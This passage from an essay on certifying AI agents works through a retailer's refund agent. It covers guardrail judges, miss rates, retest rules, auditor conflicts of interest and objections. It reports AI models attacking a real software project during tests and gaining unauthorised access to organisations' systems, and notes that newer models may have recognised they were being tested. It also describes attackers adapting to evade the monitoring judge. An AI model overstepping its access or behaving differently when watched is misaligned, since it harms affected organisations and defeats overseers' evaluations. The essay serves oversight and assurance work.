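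AIUC's proposals to the Financial Stability Board go further than its own standard, which lists changes that need approval. The proposals would require a reassessment after changes to the model, prompts, guardrails, tools, permissions, memory, monitoring or customer population, and after a serious incident or near miss. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one when the operator can show what the change doesn't affect. For the retailer, these principles might produce the rules below. The tests in the last column are based on what each kind of patch can affect.

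| Event | Status of the certificate | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer lowers the cap, or sends more refunds to staff | Valid; the retailer notifies the issuer within five working days | The retailer repeats the cap tests and a set of ordinary refunds |
| The retailer moves the judge's threshold within the agreed range | Valid, with new figures | The retailer reruns all 10,400 cases and sends the issuer the raw results |
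| The retailer adds a guardrail or prompt line after an incident | Miss and false-block rates provisional for 30 days | An outside tester replays the incident, tries variants and look-alikes, and tests the patch together with the other guardrails |
| The supplier replaces the judge's model | Miss and false-block rates suspended; the cap entry stands | All 10,400 cases, new attacks and a sabotage test |
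| The supplier replaces or retrains the agent's model | All entries except the cap suspended | The full set of tests, including ordinary conversations |
| The agent gains a tool that can move money | Suspended until the issuer has checked whether the tool bypasses the payment service | A new hazard analysis and attempts by every route |
| One refund exceeds the cap | Suspended at once | Reconstruction of the incident and a new review of the code |
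| Ten of the last 100 known bad refunds got through | Miss rate suspended | A new sample that includes the missed cases |
| A quarterly test or sabotage test is overdue | Suspended | The overdue test |

A single refund above the cap contradicts the certificate, because the entry on the cap allows no exceptions. A single theft below the cap is consistent with the certificate, because the certified miss rate is 3.0%, with an interval that extends to 5.2%. If the true rate were 5.2%, ten or more misses among 100 bad refunds would occur less than 5% of the time, so a count of ten is a reasonable trigger. The retailer has to search for misses, for instance with its daily list of refunds to unfamiliar accounts, or the count will stay low even if the guardrail misses many thefts.

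The issuer should not wait for ten thefts if several use the same new method, because that suggests a thief has adapted to the judge, a case the certificate excludes.

An expiry date is still useful because customers, attackers and traffic can change even when the retailer's software does not. Twelve months is a common interval. AIUC-1 has annual audits, and Cloud Security Alliance guidelines call for independent audits of an application's controls at least once a year.

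### Access, independence and pay

To produce this certificate, the auditor needs the payment service's code and settings, the logs with the version field, the retailer's incident records, including patches it tried and dropped, and a test copy of the system in which the judge can be disconnected. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, states that the standard requires auditors to review production code, configuration and logs. An auditor who sees only policies and screenshots could certify the process but not the miss rate.

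AIUC recommends that auditors rely on records of tool calls, guardrail verdicts, human approvals and their consequences instead of the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. That works well for refunds, because the payment log shows where the money went. An auditor could still read the reasoning for clues about what to investigate.

The retailer's supplier will probably not show an outside auditor how it trained the judge or which refunds appeared in the training data, so the certificate has to list these gaps as limits of the audit.

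METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in October 2026 that outsiders with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had found gaps in coverage. OpenAI has since extended that coverage. But such access usually depends on the developer's consent. Brinsa cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK AI Security Institute access, the first time it had done so with a frontier model. Anthropic has not explained the decision.

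The conclusion can also depend on who runs the evaluation. Brinsa reports that Anthropic and the institute each replayed an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. Anthropic found that its newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, and doubted that this was merely because the newer models recognised a test. The institute was less sure, because the newer models mentioned being tested far more often in its evaluations. If a developer and an independent evaluator can disagree about the same incident, a certifying body should publish its criteria before the test and record any unresolved disagreement on the certificate.

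Zeltser criticizes AIUC-1's structure in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, noting that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes possible. The company that seeks the certificate decides which agent it covers and chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

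AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC. This is reasonable to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. A company that mainly earned commission on policies underwritten by another insurer would lose less from a bad certificate. Insurance also covers only some kinds of harm. For example, nobody will file a claim if the retailer's agent upsets a buyer by revealing a surprise gift.

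To reduce the conflict of interest, the retailer's insurer could choose the auditor, or several insurers could pay auditors from a shared fund and assign them at random. The fee should be the same whether the agent passes or fails, and a second tester could repeat a sample of the work. These arrangements would cost more, and an assigned auditor might know less about refund systems than one the retailer chose. They seem worthwhile at least for agents that can cause serious harm.

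### The case for certification

Common criteria would make results comparable. Yang found that a judge's miss rate can depend heavily on whether a case sent to a person counts as a catch. If each retailer chooses its own test cases and its own way of counting, an insurer cannot tell which agent is safer. A certifying body could set both for all retailers and keep some of the cases secret.

A certificate also makes it easier to assign responsibility. If the agent pays out €480 to one customer in a day, the insurer can identify the false entry, the person who signed it and the evidence behind it. The retailer could not then call the loss an unavoidable error by an unpredictable model. But an operator could also use a certificate as an excuse, so AIUC wants financial institutions to remain accountable for the AI they use, even when it is certified.

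Certification can also reward work that customers do not see. Few shoppers will know whether the refund judge fails closed, but an insurer could charge the retailer less if it does. To get the lower premium, the retailer would have to run the sabotage test and repeat it.

The money at stake may not always justify a certificate. If 100 of 100,000 refunds are bad and each is worth €150, the certified stack would miss about three, losing €450. An outside audit would almost certainly cost more than it could save on such refunds. For a small operator, certification makes sense mainly if it brings in customers or covers larger risks. Otherwise, a cap and a few sabotage tests may be a better use of the money.

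### Objections and replies

Critics worry that certificates give false assurance. A buyer may take "certified" to mean "safe" and never read the exclusions. Even a thorough examination can miss a serious problem. After several of its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us" (quoted in Brinsa). A supplier's certificate can also mislead because it doesn't cover how the retailer configured the product.

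Printing the miss rate and the exclusions on the certificate's first page would help a careful insurer, but probably not a shopper who sees only a logo. The issuer could license the logo only for use alongside the figures. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest.

False assurance could also spread across an industry. If hundreds of agents pass the same tests, they may all share the failures that those tests miss. AIUC acknowledges that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The remedy is to use testers who have different methods and regularly add new cases.

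Another objection is that certification could delay urgent fixes. Suppose the retailer discovers on a Friday that thieves have found a way past the judge. If a patch would suspend the certificate and the fraud cover, the retailer has a financial reason to wait until Monday or to call the patch minor. The retailer should therefore always be able to release an emergency patch immediately, without the certifying body's approval, then notify that body and keep its cover for a fixed period, such as the 30 days in the table. The insurer would bear some risk from a hasty patch during that time, but it would probably lose more if the retailer left a known hole open.

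Even a pre-approved restriction can do harm. If the retailer sends all refund requests to staff over a weekend, honest customers will wait. The retailer does not need permission before applying the restriction, but it still has to monitor the effects.

The objection that certificates go out of date quickly is harder to answer. Parts of a certificate can remain valid after a patch if its claims are separate and there is an agreed plan for changes, but the measured rates do not remain valid when the model is replaced. If the supplier replaces the agent's model four times a year and each outside retest takes three weeks, the retailer has no valid miss rate for 12 weeks of the year. The retailer could shorten these gaps by keeping the old model in service until the new one has been tested, if the supplier allows that. Otherwise the insurer can rely only on the cap during those weeks, and should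 price the cover to reflect that.
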